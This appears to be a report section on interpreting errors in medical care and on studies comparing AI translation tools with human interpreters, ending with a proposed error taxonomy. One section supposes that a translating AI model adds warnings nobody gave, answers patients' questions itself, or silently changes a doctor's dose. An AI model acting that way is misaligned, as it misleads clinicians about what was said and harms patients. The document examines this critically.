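However, two internists decided what counted as helpful, judging from the doctor's side of the conversation. The patient may not have wanted the interpreter to bring up her finances. At least the doctor knew that the remark about funding came from the interpreter and could ask the patient about it.

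### Help that spoils a test

Torkpoor and colleagues recorded 19 dementia assessments between 2015 and 2017, in languages including Arabic, Somali and Macedonian. The clinic asked for authorized healthcare interpreters every time, but of the 15 interpreters who came, only two were authorized in any field, and nine had no formal training.

Some interpreters supplied a word when the patient couldn't find it. Some left out words or sentences that the patient repeated, or corrected remarks that seemed out of place. In most visits these changes would be harmless and even kind. But difficulty finding words is one of the most common symptoms of dementia, so an interpreter who supplies the missing word hides a symptom the clinician is looking for and makes the patient sound healthier than he is.

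Other changes made patients sound worse. One patient had a minute to name as many animals as possible and did so without difficulty, but the interpreter couldn't remember the Swedish for several of them and made words up, including something like "eyenoceros" for a rhinoceros and "crawlanimal" for a reptile. A clinician could easily conclude that the patient was confused.

In another assessment, the clinician asked which day of the week it was, but the interpreter asked in Somali which week it was. The patient asked what that meant. The clinician took this for a failure to understand and listed the weekdays, although the test's instructions forbid clues. The patient worked out what the interpreter meant and corrected the word. Afterwards the clinician said that the interpreting had felt good because the interpreter spoke fluent Swedish.

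Small changes of grammar can also make an answer ambiguous. An interpreter turned a question about depression, "Have you lost interest in your looks?", into a statement for an Arabic-speaking patient, "You no longer care about your looks." The patient said no, which could mean "No, that's wrong" or "No, I don't", but the clinician heard only a "no" to the original question.

Whether a change helps therefore depends on why the clinician is asking. An interpreter can smooth over a patient's hesitation when she is giving a pharmacist her address, but should preserve it when a neurologist is testing her speech, even if her words are the same. The interpreter may not know the clinician's purpose, and four of the interpreters had never worked at a dementia assessment before.

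### The same behavior in language models

A language model that translates could also add remarks, give opinions or answer for the patient. Measurements of translation support some of these possibilities. The rest are inferences from how developers train chat models and from what human interpreters do. The examples in the table are invented.

| Behavior | Example | Basis for expecting it |
|---|---|---|
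| Added warning | "Take aspirin with your clopidogrel" gains "but do not combine blood thinners". | Inferred. Researchers have measured models inserting unspoken text when correcting transcripts, but not warnings in particular. |
| Softened bad news | "The treatment has stopped working" becomes "The treatment is not working as well as we hoped". | Inferred. |
| Tidied speech | "The thing, the, you know, for the door" becomes "the key". | Measured in translations of hesitant speech. The effect on diagnosis is inferred. |
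| Summary | "My back hurt at night and I had to get up and rub it" becomes "I have back pain". | Shortening measured in translations of long documents. Inferred for conversation. |
| Direct answer | A patient asks whether she can also take ibuprofen, and the software replies. | Inferred. |

An added warning can be correct in general but dangerous for a particular patient. Cardiologists often prescribe aspirin and clopidogrel together after fitting a stent, to help keep it open. A patient who hears a general warning against combining blood thinners might stop taking one of them, believing that the cardiologist had told her to.

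Human interpreters often change bad news, as they did with prognosis in the cancer clinics that Butow's team studied. A model might do something similar because developers train it to be considerate. Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in healthcare, that current systems often miss emotional tone and nuance. This doesn't show that the systems soften bad news, because a flat translation could just as easily make a gentle doctor sound harsh. The reviewers also warn that most of the evidence comes from written translation, with little on live interpreting.

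There is better evidence that speech translation software tidies what people say. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* reports that dropped hesitations were among the most common errors. In pipelines with a cleanup step, part of this tidying is deliberate. That is sensible for a conversation about appointments, but in a dementia assessment, software that removed a patient's false starts and repetitions would make the same mistake as the Swedish interpreters, perhaps more consistently.

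How patients speak can carry meaning that a clean transcript loses. The Hmong study examined 93 stories about pain that 27 patients told in primary care clinics in Wisconsin. The patients stretched sounds, raised their voices and repeated key words to convey how bad the pain was and how much it worried them. Interpreters often failed to pass this on. A speech pipeline would lose the stretched sounds and loudness during recognition, and a cleanup step might then delete the repetitions.

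The Hmong patients' interpreters also summarized, leaving out parts of the patients' stories. A patient who says she has to get out of bed and massage her back is describing how severe the pain is and when it comes, and a summary like "back pain" omits both. In *Patient and clinician experiences of language barriers*, mental health clinicians in Qatar described summarizing as a recurring problem with untrained interpreters and said that assessing the risk of suicide depends on nuances that such interpreters may miss. For example, an interpreter could summarize both "I don't want to wake up tomorrow" and "I'm very tired of all this" as "She is feeling low."

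Direct answers may be the hardest to notice. If a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her new tablets, a chat model can produce a fluent reply in her language in a second or two. The reply may be wrong for her, since the model may know nothing about her kidneys or her other drugs. Even if it is right, her question doesn't reach the doctor, who therefore doesn't learn that she takes ibuprofen.

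The human evidence is only a rough guide to how often a model would answer a question instead of translating it. A daughter answers for her mother because she has been living with the illness, whereas a model would answer because its training rewarded answering questions, and the instruction to translate might not override that. A test in which patients ask questions that a model could easily answer would be more informative than any comparison with relatives.

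### Asking openly and changing silently

In the California clinic, the interpreter who wasn't sure whether the patient should take the cough medicine two or four times a day asked the doctor. Translation software could also check a doubtful instruction with the doctor, or it could correct the instruction without telling anyone. Suppose a doctor says "two extra-strength Tylenol every four hours" and the software's model has learned that every six hours is usual. The software could put "six" in the Spanish, or it could show the doctor the question "Did you mean every four hours?"

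Asking the doctor is useful even if the software is wrong about the dose. If the doctor said the wrong number, asking him and silently correcting him both get the right dose to the patient. But after a silent correction he still thinks he said six, or still believes that four is right, and he may repeat the mistake in the prescription or at the next visit. If the number was right, asking takes a few seconds, while a silent correction gives the patient an instruction that her doctor never gave.

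One interpreter in Wu and Rawal's study described tactfully questioning a suspicious dose by pretending to have misunderstood it and asking the doctor to confirm the number of tablets and how often to take them. The pretense protects the doctor's pride and the interpreter's standing in the clinic. Developers don't need to protect software's standing, so they can have it ask directly.

Too many clarifying questions from an AI interpreter would make a conversation unbearable, and doctors would probably start dismissing them unread. In the California figures, professional interpreters asked for clarification roughly ten times a visit, which gives some idea of what people will tolerate. But ten questions from a person may be less irritating than ten from a screen, and the interpreters' questions were presumably worth asking.

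A patient also has to understand a question to answer it freely. In one Swedish assessment, a clinician asked about visual hallucinations. The interpreter had trouble with the term and asked the patient in Macedonian whether she ever saw pictures. She answered that she had plenty of woven ones. The interpreter didn't translate this and told the clinician that the patient didn't understand the question. To the clinician, the interpreter's difficulty with a medical term looked like a symptom of dementia. A model could mislead the clinician in the opposite direction if it kept rephrasing a question until the patient gave a usable answer and passed on only that answer, because the clinician wouldn't see how much help the patient had needed.

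## AI tools tested against human interpreters and translators

Researchers and vendors have given software and professional interpreters and translators the same medical speech or text and compared the results. In Spanish the software has sometimes come close to the professionals, but in Somali, Burmese and Swahili it has done far worse. The tests differ so much in material and scoring that a hospital could find published support for almost any decision. Models also change faster than journals publish studies of them, so a 2024 model's score is weak evidence about the models hospitals can buy now.

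### Scripted lines in English and Spanish

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues published a comparison of certified medical interpreters with LingualAI, a speech pipeline from their own institution. They wrote three conversations set in an ear, nose and throat clinic, with 18 lines for the clinician in English and 15 for the patient in Spanish. Two pairs of native speakers acted every line, and both LingualAI and two certified interpreters interpreted the lines. Nine bilingual clinicians, who did not know which recordings came from LingualAI, rated the recordings from 1 to 5 on twelve qualities.

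The researchers tested whether LingualAI was non-inferior, meaning at most slightly worse than the standard it was compared with. They set the margin for a tolerable shortfall at 0.30 points in advance. LingualAI counted as non-inferior on a given quality if the upper end of the confidence interval for its shortfall was below 0.30.

| Quality | Interpreters' average lead | Upper end of the interval | Did LingualAI pass? |
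|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | No |
| Grammar | 0.21 | 0.34 | No |
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.39 | 0.64 | No |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Clinical confidence | 0.61 | 0.84 | No |
| Fluency | 1.13 | 1.49 | No |

The app also failed on pacing, prosody and overall quality. The researchers had named terminology, meaning and clarity as the primary qualities, and the app passed on two of those three.

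Although LingualAI passed, it did slightly worse than the interpreters, by less than the researchers had agreed to tolerate. On meaning, it averaged 4.70 and the interpreters averaged 4.82, a difference that an ordinary paired test found statistically significant (P = 0.024). When the researchers tried a stricter margin of 0.20 on the first two conversations, only terminology passed.

An average also doesn't show whether a shortfall comes from many lines or just one. Suppose an app matched the interpreters on 32 of the 33 lines, but on the last line every rater gave the app a 1 and the interpreters a 5. The app's average would be lower by 4 divided by 33, or about 0.12, which is almost exactly LingualAI's shortfall on meaning. The app could still pass the test, even if that line gave the dose. Singh and colleagues' own review suggests that nothing like this happened with LingualAI, because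 most of the faults they found were in delivery.

The raters didn't agree very well. Krippendorff's alpha, which works on the same scale as kappa, was 0.31. This is less bad than it looks, because most ratings were 5 and alpha can be low when ratings vary little. But the clinicians had no joint practice session, and they tired of the work, with eight rating the first conversation and only four the third. They may also have recognized the synthetic voice. Singh and colleagues argue that this would have lowered the app's ratings, which is plausible.

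LingualAI took an average of 9.7 seconds to process each message. The paper describes this as within a typical conversational pause, but it is a long silence after every remark. The routine visits that Jackson and colleagues recorded in Seattle had about 113 utterances each. At 9.7 seconds per utterance, the waiting alone would take 18 minutes, longer than the visits.

The cost is more attractive. Singh and colleagues estimate that a ten-minute conversation costs three or four cents with the app, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 with an interpreter by phone or video. Their estimate for the app covers only computing, not pay for the certified interpreters they recommend to supervise it and step in when needed.

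### Real doctors' speech in six languages

Feinberg and colleagues set a harder task. In early 2026, an investigator read their 14 passages of real doctors' speech, including every "um" and "ah", into Google Translate's voice mode on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. Interpreters heard the original recordings. All had completed a four-week course in 2024 or 2025, and none had national certification. Professional translators who had not seen the original then translated both versions back into English. Two researchers marked the differences, and a clinician with 25 years of experience judged which differences mattered clinically, without knowing which version came from the app.

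| Language | App: clinically wrong, of 14 | Interpreter: clinically wrong, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| All six | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

The app's error rate was 14.3% for Spanish and Vietnamese together and 42.9% for the other four languages. Each language had only one interpreter, so the results depend heavily on the individual interpreters. Three of the interpreters' four clinical errors were in Amharic, where the app did only slightly worse than the interpreter. In the other five languages, the interpreters made one clinical error in 70 passages.

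The paper gives two different sets of test statistics. For clinical errors, the abstract has a chi-square of 45.07 and the results section has 24.00. For errors of wording, the figures are 19.78 and 7.12. The counts in the table show which set is right. The researchers used McNemar's test, which looks only at passages that one side got right and the other got wrong. If the app alone was wrong in *b* passages and the interpreter alone in *c*, the statistic is

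(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

For clinical errors, *b* − *c* must be 28 − 4 = 24. Since *b* + *c* can't be smaller than *b* − *c*, the statistic can't exceed 24² / 24 = 24. The results section's 24.00 is therefore correct, and the abstract's 45.07 is impossible. By the same reasoning, the statistic for wording can't exceed 11, which rules out 19.78, while 7.12 fits a split of 14 passages to 3. The conclusion still holds because 24.00 is highly significant.

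A value of exactly 24 also means that *c* was zero, so the app failed on every passage where an interpreter made a clinical error. Those passages may have been hard. The person translating them back into English may also have introduced some of the errors, a risk Feinberg and colleagues acknowledge.

The results for Burmese and Swahili are stranger. In Burmese, the app made 8 clinical errors but only 4 wording errors, although the clinician was supposed to review only passages with wording errors. The numbers would make sense if the table counted only "totally wrong" passages as wording errors and the clinician also found serious problems in "partially wrong" ones.

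A more serious weakness is how the two researchers divided the coding. They checked their agreement on 20 passages, where kappa was 0.85, then split the rest by condition, so that one apparently coded the app and the other the interpreters. The clinician saw only what they flagged. If the researcher who coded the app was stricter, that accounts for part of the gap, but it probably doesn't explain why the app had 28 errors and the interpreters had 4.

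The conditions were not quite equal either. Having an investigator read aloud probably helped the app, because the sound is clearer than when a doctor talks while turning away to wash her hands. But one passage ran to 140 words, more than a sensible doctor would say before pausing. Google Translate and the interpreters might both have done better with the same speech in short pieces, and in a clinic the interpreters could have interrupted.

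LingualAI and Google Translate had very different results in these two studies, and software quality is only one possible reason. LingualAI was tested on short, tidy lines in the language pair where software does best. Google Translate was tested on long, untidy passages, and even in Spanish it got 2 of 14 clinically wrong. Nobody has tested LingualAI on Feinberg's passages or Google Translate on Singh's script, so it isn't clear which tool is better.

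### Chinese consultations in Japanese

Between April and September 2025, Chao and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Google Translate and UD Talk on real conversations. Professional interpreters rated GPT-4o far above the other two tools, but the study had no human interpreting for comparison.

The eight interpreters rated only 40 of the 2,450 exchanges. One investigator chose the 40 after excluding any exchanges that all three tools had translated identically. That exclusion can't have mattered much, because GPT-4o matched Google Translate in only 5% of exchanges. The investigator's choice could have mattered more, because someone looking for instructive examples will tend to pick those where the tools differ most. GPT-4o also had help that the other two tools did not, because its prompt explained who was speaking and whether the clinic was for heart or lung patients.

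Fourteen Japanese residents of Taiwan also rated how satisfied they were with 25 exchanges. The paper's text reports a median of 5 out of 5 for GPT-4o, but its table shows 2 for GPT-4o and 5 for UD Talk. The table's columns are almost certainly in the wrong order, because the abstract matches the text and the residents mostly recommended ChatGPT.

Even the paper's examples of GPT-4o's success contain changes that an error study would mark. In one, a family member says in Chinese that the patient's kidney index is very bad and that he really can't have any more injections. Google Translate and UD Talk split up the Chinese term and produced something about the index finger of his kidney. GPT-4o correctly gave "kidney function", but its Japanese version added that someone had told the family member injections were out of the question. This addition turns a relative's worry into what a doctor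 might take for a colleague's medical advice.

In the other example, a patient is worried because his head keeps feeling *zhàng*, a word for swelling or a sense of fullness. Google Translate and UD Talk translated this as the head being swollen. GPT-4o translated it as the head feeling foggy, which the paper's commentary calls clinically accurate, but pressure in the head and a foggy head can suggest different problems. GPT-4o's translations are clearly better Japanese, and its version of the kidney example is far better medically, but its errors are much harder to spot than one like a kidney with a finger.

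### What patients prefer

Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026) describes a study in which 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients watched simulated postoperative visits, some interpreted by AI and others by a human over video. They valued the AI for speed, convenience and privacy in routine matters, but preferred the human for complex or emotional conversations. They worried that the AI would miss dialects and emotional nuance, and that the video service would cause delays and inaccuracies.

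*AI Medical Interpreter Findings in the NEJM Catalyst Study* (Abramovitch, 2026), a post by No Barrier's chief operating officer, identifies the products as No Barrier's AI interpreter and the video service Jeenie. The NEJM Catalyst study gives hospitals a reason to offer patients a choice, but it measured only preferences, not accuracy.

### Discharge instructions on paper

Tests of written translation are larger and often better designed, partly because translators can take their time grading a page. The most informative is *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, by Martos and colleagues, from September 2025. They took 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given families in 2023 and 2024 and divided them into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. A professional vendor and Azure AI Translator each translated the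 sections into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. Other professional translators then graded the translations without knowing which version was which.

Azure AI Translator is a neural machine translation system, built only to translate, rather than a general language model. The hospital tried both kinds of software on two sets of instructions per language, and its language staff preferred the translation system. Its informatics leaders also feared that a language model would invent text. The results are therefore for the system that the hospital thought safer.

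| Language | Sections with an error that could affect care: AI | Professional | Whole instructions with such an error: AI | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the professionals and the AI each had ten faulty sections, but the professionals' were in 4 sets of instructions and the AI's were in 8. Because a family takes home the whole set, twice as many families would have received a faulty one from the AI. With only 34 sets, the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.22), but counting only sections would not have shown it.

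The professional translations were also worse than one might expect. More than half of the professional Chinese translations had at least one error that could affect care. A hospital that requires professional translation into Chinese can expect considerably better work than this software produces, but not work free of dangerous errors.

Martos and colleagues set a non-inferiority margin of 0.20 points, stricter than Singh's. In Spanish, the AI was non-inferior on adequacy and error severity, narrowly missed non-inferiority on meaning, and was clearly worse on fluency. In the other three languages, it was worse on every measure.

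The hospital also tried to improve the software by giving it documents that professionals had translated: 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. When bilingual staff compared the results blind, only the Vietnamese translations had improved. The vendor did not offer this option for Somali, where the software most needed improvement.

Results were better for emergency department instructions in a study published online in 2025. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, Kokorelias and colleagues reported accuracy of about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and about 80% for Google Translate. At most 6% of the full instructions could have caused harm.

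If 90% of sentences are translated without error and errors fall independently, a ten-sentence sheet has only a 35% chance of being error-free (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Kong's low figure for harm suggests that most of those errors would be harmless. But the 6% for harm and Martos's 88% for Chinese both count whole instructions in which a grader found a potentially serious error, and they differ by a factor of about fifteen. The tools and instructions differed, and the graders may have defined "serious" quite differently. Martos's threshold included errors that would merely delay care.

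Translation software has improved over the years, at least for Chinese. A 2019 study found that Google Translate got 92% of Spanish sentences and 81% of Chinese sentences right in emergency department instructions. A 2021 study found 94% for Spanish, 82% for Chinese and 55% for Armenian. Kong's figure of at least 90% for Chinese is higher than both, although the studies used different instructions.

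### Newer models and automatic scores

The newest models in these comparisons date from late 2025. Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on 22 public documents about vaccines and cancer. Each model translated the documents from English into eight languages, including Tagalog and Haitian Creole, which have little training text.

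The researchers had the models translate their own output back into English, then used a program called LaBSE to score how close the result was in meaning to the original, with 1 as the maximum. No human graded the translations. The models averaged between 0.92 and 0.99. The average was 0.952 for the two languages with little training text and 0.948 for Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese.

If this result held up in clinics, it would be very good news, because a 2024 study of pediatric discharge instructions had found significantly more serious errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish or Portuguese. To test the result, the researchers had different models do the back-translation, in case a model was reversing its own mistakes, and the scores hardly changed. They also checked whether Tagalog scored well only because the translations left 68% of the English medical terms in English, and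 found no sign of this.

The main difficulty is LaBSE. Anyaegbuna and colleagues concede that such scores may miss an invented dose or a reversal of "take" and "do not take", the errors a hospital most needs to find. The professional translations' scores are another reason for caution. When translated back into English, they scored 0.92 to 0.94, no better than the models and well below Claude Opus 4.5's 0.987. This is probably because a model's translation stays close to the English wording and comes back almost unchanged, while a professional rewrites a sentence so that a patient can follow it. But Claude may also have preserved the meaning better than the professionals did.

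Scores on a second measure, which compared the models' translations directly with the professional ones, did differ between languages. They were 0.879 for the languages with the most training text and 0.837 for Tagalog and Haitian Creole, a statistically significant difference. The paper's discussion nonetheless calls the performance "equivalent", although its results section correctly says that failing to find a difference doesn't demonstrate equivalence.

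The documents were also easy to translate. Professionals wrote them for the public, and the models may have seen them and their official translations in training. Shuffling the sentences made no significant difference in 83% of cases, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the result. Still, a leaflet about the measles vaccine is very different from a tired resident's free-text instructions. Kimi K2's content filter blocked two translations, probably because of anatomical terms.

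Automatic scores can reverse the ranking that human raters give. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, used word-overlap scores to compare GPT-4o and two smaller language models with Google Translate, Bing and DeepL on two simulated consultation summaries in Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese. The traditional tools generally did better, yet the interpreters in Chao's study rated GPT-4o far above Google Translate. The two studies used different languages and texts, but the measure probably matters as well. A word-for-word translation can share more words with a professional translation than a freer version that conveys the meaning better.

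### Vendors' own studies

Two companies have published tests of their own products. In *No Barrier AI Outperforms Traditional Medical Interpreters in First Study*, Heldenberg, No Barrier's chief executive, compares the company's software with phone interpreters from two agencies. Both sides interpreted 91 sentences from a conversation between an English-speaking doctor and a Spanish-speaking patient, and two outside certified interpreters graded the results blind.

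| Type of error | No Barrier | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 17 | 53 | 70 |
| Addition | 14 | 32 | 55 |
| Substitution | 28 | 32 | 39 |
| Medical terminology | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| Total | 64 | 135 | 187 |

The post gives the agencies' figures for each type only as ranges, but the lower ends add up to exactly 135 and the upper ends to 187, so the lower figures probably belong to one agency and the upper figures to the other.

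Unlike Feinberg's study, this count compares people and software interpreting the same sentences under the same rules, and it fits the pattern of omissions by people and substitutions by machines. Omissions made up 27% of the software's errors and 37% to 39% of the interpreters'. Substitutions made up 44% of the software's errors and 21% to 24% of the interpreters'. The software made fewer than half as many errors overall as the better agency, but almost as many substitutions (28 compared with 32). In the California clinic, coders had rated substitutions serious about twice as often as omissions, so the error total probably overstates the software's advantage.

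The design has strengths, including blind graders and both directions of translation. But the company chose the sentences and the agencies, and it offers the full results only on request. The post doesn't describe the interpreters' training, so a win over "traditional medical interpreters" is hard to interpret. The company claims 25.3% higher accuracy than the agencies' average, but its own scores, 6.38 against 5.59 and 4.93, give 21%. It first published these results in October 2024 and reposted them in May 2026, so they describe a product that is at least two years old.

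Boostlingo, which sells both human and AI interpreting, compared two of its own AI systems with Meta's SeamlessM4T and an unnamed commercial competitor. Bolton's *Measuring AI Interpreting Accuracy* reports the results, which scored the systems on three automatic measures using 308 utterances in English and Spanish, 256 from real medical interpreting sessions and 52 from a staged one. On GEMBA, the measure that uses a language model as the grader, Boostlingo's best system averaged 87.3 and one competitor averaged 69.5.

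Real audio is a considerable advantage over a script. But the study had no human interpreter, so it can show only that Boostlingo's software scored higher than other software, not that either is good enough for a clinic. A language model that grades translations may also give high scores to fluent prose that hides errors.

### Average ratings and dangerous errors

The studies can be lined up by what they compared and what they measured.

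| Study | Tool and date | Material | Compared with | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | LingualAI, published May 2026 | Scripted speech, both directions | Two certified interpreters | Average ratings |
| Feinberg and colleagues | Google Translate voice mode, early 2026 | Real doctors' speech, from English | Interpreters with a four-week course | Passages with a clinical error |
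| Chao and colleagues | GPT-4o, Google Translate and UD Talk, 2025 | Real consultations, Chinese to Japanese | Other software | Ratings of 40 chosen exchanges |
| Martos and colleagues | Azure AI Translator, published September 2025 | Real discharge instructions, from English | Professional translations | Ratings and errors that could affect care |
| Kong and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate, published 2025 | Discharge instructions, from English | Each other | Accurate sentences and potential harm |
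| Anyaegbuna and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, late 2025 | Public leaflets, from English | Professional translations | Automatic scores |
| Heldenberg | No Barrier, first published October 2024 | Prepared sentences, both directions | Phone interpreters | Ratings and errors by type |
| Bolton | Boostlingo, undated | Mostly real speech, both directions | Other software | Automatic scores |

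In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. Emergency doctors wrote four sets of instructions, and each tool translated them into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional translators gave the tools similar average scores (3.79, 3.60 and 3.50 out of 5). But Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful content in three of their twelve translations, often because of a mistranslated abbreviation, while ChatGPT-4 produced none.

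The averages differ little between tools, but the count of harmful errors suggests that a hospital's choice of tool might matter a lot. However, finding no harmful errors in twelve is still compatible with a true rate of one in five.

Most of these tests translate from English, so they cover what the doctor says or writes but not the patient's answers. Kokorelias and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Genovese and colleagues, which found that AI often translated short, simple messages from English adequately but made more errors when translating into English. But No Barrier's software scored slightly higher when translating into English (6.51) than into Spanish (6.26). LingualAI's terminology and meaning stayed within the margin in both directions.

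If patients' speech turns out to be harder in practice, one reason may be that researchers haven't yet tested much of it. A patient describing an odd pain uses vaguer words than a doctor giving a dose, and may be frightened or short of breath. Actors played the patients in the LingualAI test, and they were presumably not frightened or short of breath.

### Spanish, other languages and live conversation

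The evidence for AI is strongest in Spanish. For written instructions, a translation system from 2025 made errors that could affect care in the same share of sections as professionals did. Current language models may well do better, but none of these studies had people grade one. For speech, LingualAI came close to certified interpreters on the meaning of short scripted lines. Google Translate made 2 clinical errors in 14 long passages and the interpreter made none, but those numbers are too small to show which is more accurate. A hospital could reasonably use AI for a first draft in Spanish, but the evidence doesn't support sending that draft to a patient unchecked, since about a quarter of the Spanish instructions in Seattle had at least one error that could affect care.

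A hospital can't rely on the Spanish results for other languages, and sorting languages into "common" and "less common" is only a rough guide. Chinese has more than a billion speakers, yet half of the Chinese sections from Azure AI Translator had errors that could matter. Vietnamese was in Feinberg's better group, and Wu's translators found nothing harmful in the Vietnamese translations, but the language did badly in Seattle. Kokorelias and colleagues attribute the weaker Russian results in Kong's study to the complexity of the doctors' sentences, not to the number of Russian speakers.

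Somali, Burmese and Swahili had the worst human-graded results. The late-2025 models are the most hopeful development for patients who speak these languages, but Anyaegbuna and colleagues did not test any of the three. The 92% error rate from Seattle is out of date, but there will be no newer figure until professional translators grade a current model's Somali discharge instructions.

Vendors promote live two-way conversation more than any other use, but it has the least evidence. Singh and colleagues used actors, Feinberg and colleagues included no patients' speech, and Chao and colleagues translated the consultations after they were over. None of these designs can show what happens after an error. In a real visit, a patient can look puzzled and the doctor can rephrase, so some errors would do no damage, but others would lead to further mistakes. If the app turns "Does it hurt when you breathe?"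 into "Does it hurt when you eat?", the patient's "no" is translated correctly, but the doctor rules out the wrong possibility.

Researchers who have studied live use have mostly asked people how it went. Feinberg and colleagues cite a study of voice translation in real consultations, in which health professionals said they had achieved their goals more than 80% of the time but were satisfied with the quality of communication only 54% of the time. Feinberg and colleagues infer that clinicians overestimate how well the conversation went, but the clinicians might also have reached simple goals through a clumsy conversation. Distinguishing between these explanations would require recordings and someone to compare the two languages, as Flores and colleagues did with human interpreters in 2003.

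## An error taxonomy for language models that translate or mediate

LingualAI's testers reported average ratings, Feinberg and colleagues counted passages with a clinical error, and the clinic studies counted errors by type. A hospital can't compare these results to learn whether its software makes the same mistakes as its interpreters. To find out, someone has to code the errors of both in the same way.

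The coding scheme below takes its main error types and its severity scale from the studies of human interpreters. The combination of fields and most of the rulings on hard cases are new. Nobody has yet tested whether coders can apply the scheme consistently.

### What to record for each error

| Field | What the coder records | Published or new |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Omission, addition, substitution, editorializing, false fluency, answering for a speaker, wrong speaker, or no output | Published, except the last two |
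| Direction | Clinician to patient, or patient to clinician | Published |
| Clinical content | Allergy, dose, symptom, consent, follow-up or other | Adapted |
| Stage of origin | Capture, recognition, cleanup, translation, voice or unknown | Adapted |
| Severity | Insignificant, mild, moderate, high or potentially life threatening | Published |
| Noticeable | Whether anyone present could have noticed the error, and who | New |
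| Corrected | Whether anyone corrected the error, and when | Adapted |

The first five types come from Flores's team, and Nápoles and colleagues added answering for a speaker. The severity scale is Gany's. Software tests should keep its top level, which Nápoles and colleagues dropped, because finding life-threatening errors is a major reason for testing.

The direction of interpretation can affect whether an error reaches the clinical note. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 interpreter errors into five scenes in Spanish and English, half in interpreting the patient and half in interpreting the clinician. They played recordings of the scenes to two AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the note. Of the ten errors in interpreting the patient, eight appeared in one scribe's notes and all ten in the other's.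 Of the ten in interpreting the clinician, three appeared in the first scribe's notes and two in the second's. One likely reason is that the scribes could use the clinician's original English. An error in interpreting the patient is therefore more likely to end up in the patient's record, where the next doctor will read it.

Recording the clinical content lets a hospital see whether its software often makes mistakes about a particular subject, such as allergies. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the protocol for a study of AI-written discharge documents, similarly lists errors in dosages, allergy information and follow-up plans among those that doctors should record. This taxonomy also includes consent because a patient can misunderstand an operation she agrees to even if no one makes a mistake about a drug or a symptom.

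To identify the stage where an error began, evaluators need the software's intermediate text. Rabotin and colleagues had only the finished notes, so when Spanish content was missing they couldn't tell whether speech recognition had failed or the language model had left it out. Evaluators should ask the vendor for the intermediate text before the test. If they can't get it, they should record the stage as "unknown".

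The last two fields need to stay separate. A blood pressure of 100 over 610 is noticeable even if no one in the room questions it, and better-trained staff might catch a similar error next time. Coders should judge whether an error was noticeable from what each person could hear, see and understand at the time, because almost any error looks obvious in a bilingual transcript.

### Hard cases

Many disputes disappear if coders record what the listener received and leave the cause to the stage field.

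Invented content, which AI researchers call hallucination, is an addition if it corresponds to nothing in the original and a substitution if it replaces something. It doesn't need its own type, because human interpreters also pass on things nobody said, and a category reserved for machines would prevent a fair comparison between the two. Rabotin and colleagues describe a case that is harder to classify. A patient said that he didn't hear well and sometimes had ringing in his right ear. The interpreter passed on only the ringing, and one scribe then wrote that there were "no other hearing problems". The researchers counted this as the interpreter's error reaching the note, but acknowledged that it could be a hallucination. Reclassifying this case and one like it would lower that scribe's rate from 55% to 45%. It is simpler to record two errors, an omission by the interpreter and an addition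 by the scribe.

If software drops the "not" from "do not take aspirin", the error can look like a very small omission, but the patient has received the opposite instruction. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis*, which concerns AI-prepared medical histories, gives reversals their own type, "polarity error". In this taxonomy, they count as substitutions with an extra mark, so that evaluators can still total them. The mark shouldn't raise the severity automatically, because many reversals don't affect care, such as those in small talk about the weather.

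Software can also get every word right but attribute them to the wrong person. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of AI scribes, describes how a clinician's question can turn into a patient's statement. Similarly, if a patient's daughter says "She stopped taking them," the doctor might receive it as the patient's own account. "Wrong speaker" has to be a separate error type because the words haven't changed, so none of the interpreter categories fits.

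Output in a language the patient doesn't know counts as no output, however good the translation is. A wrong word borrowed from a related language or dialect counts as false fluency. Register, meaning how formal or technical the wording is, is harder to code consistently. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) found essentially no overlap between the register errors that different human annotators marked. Coders should therefore ignore register errors unless they change the meaning or leave the patient unable to understand, and should code those as substitutions.

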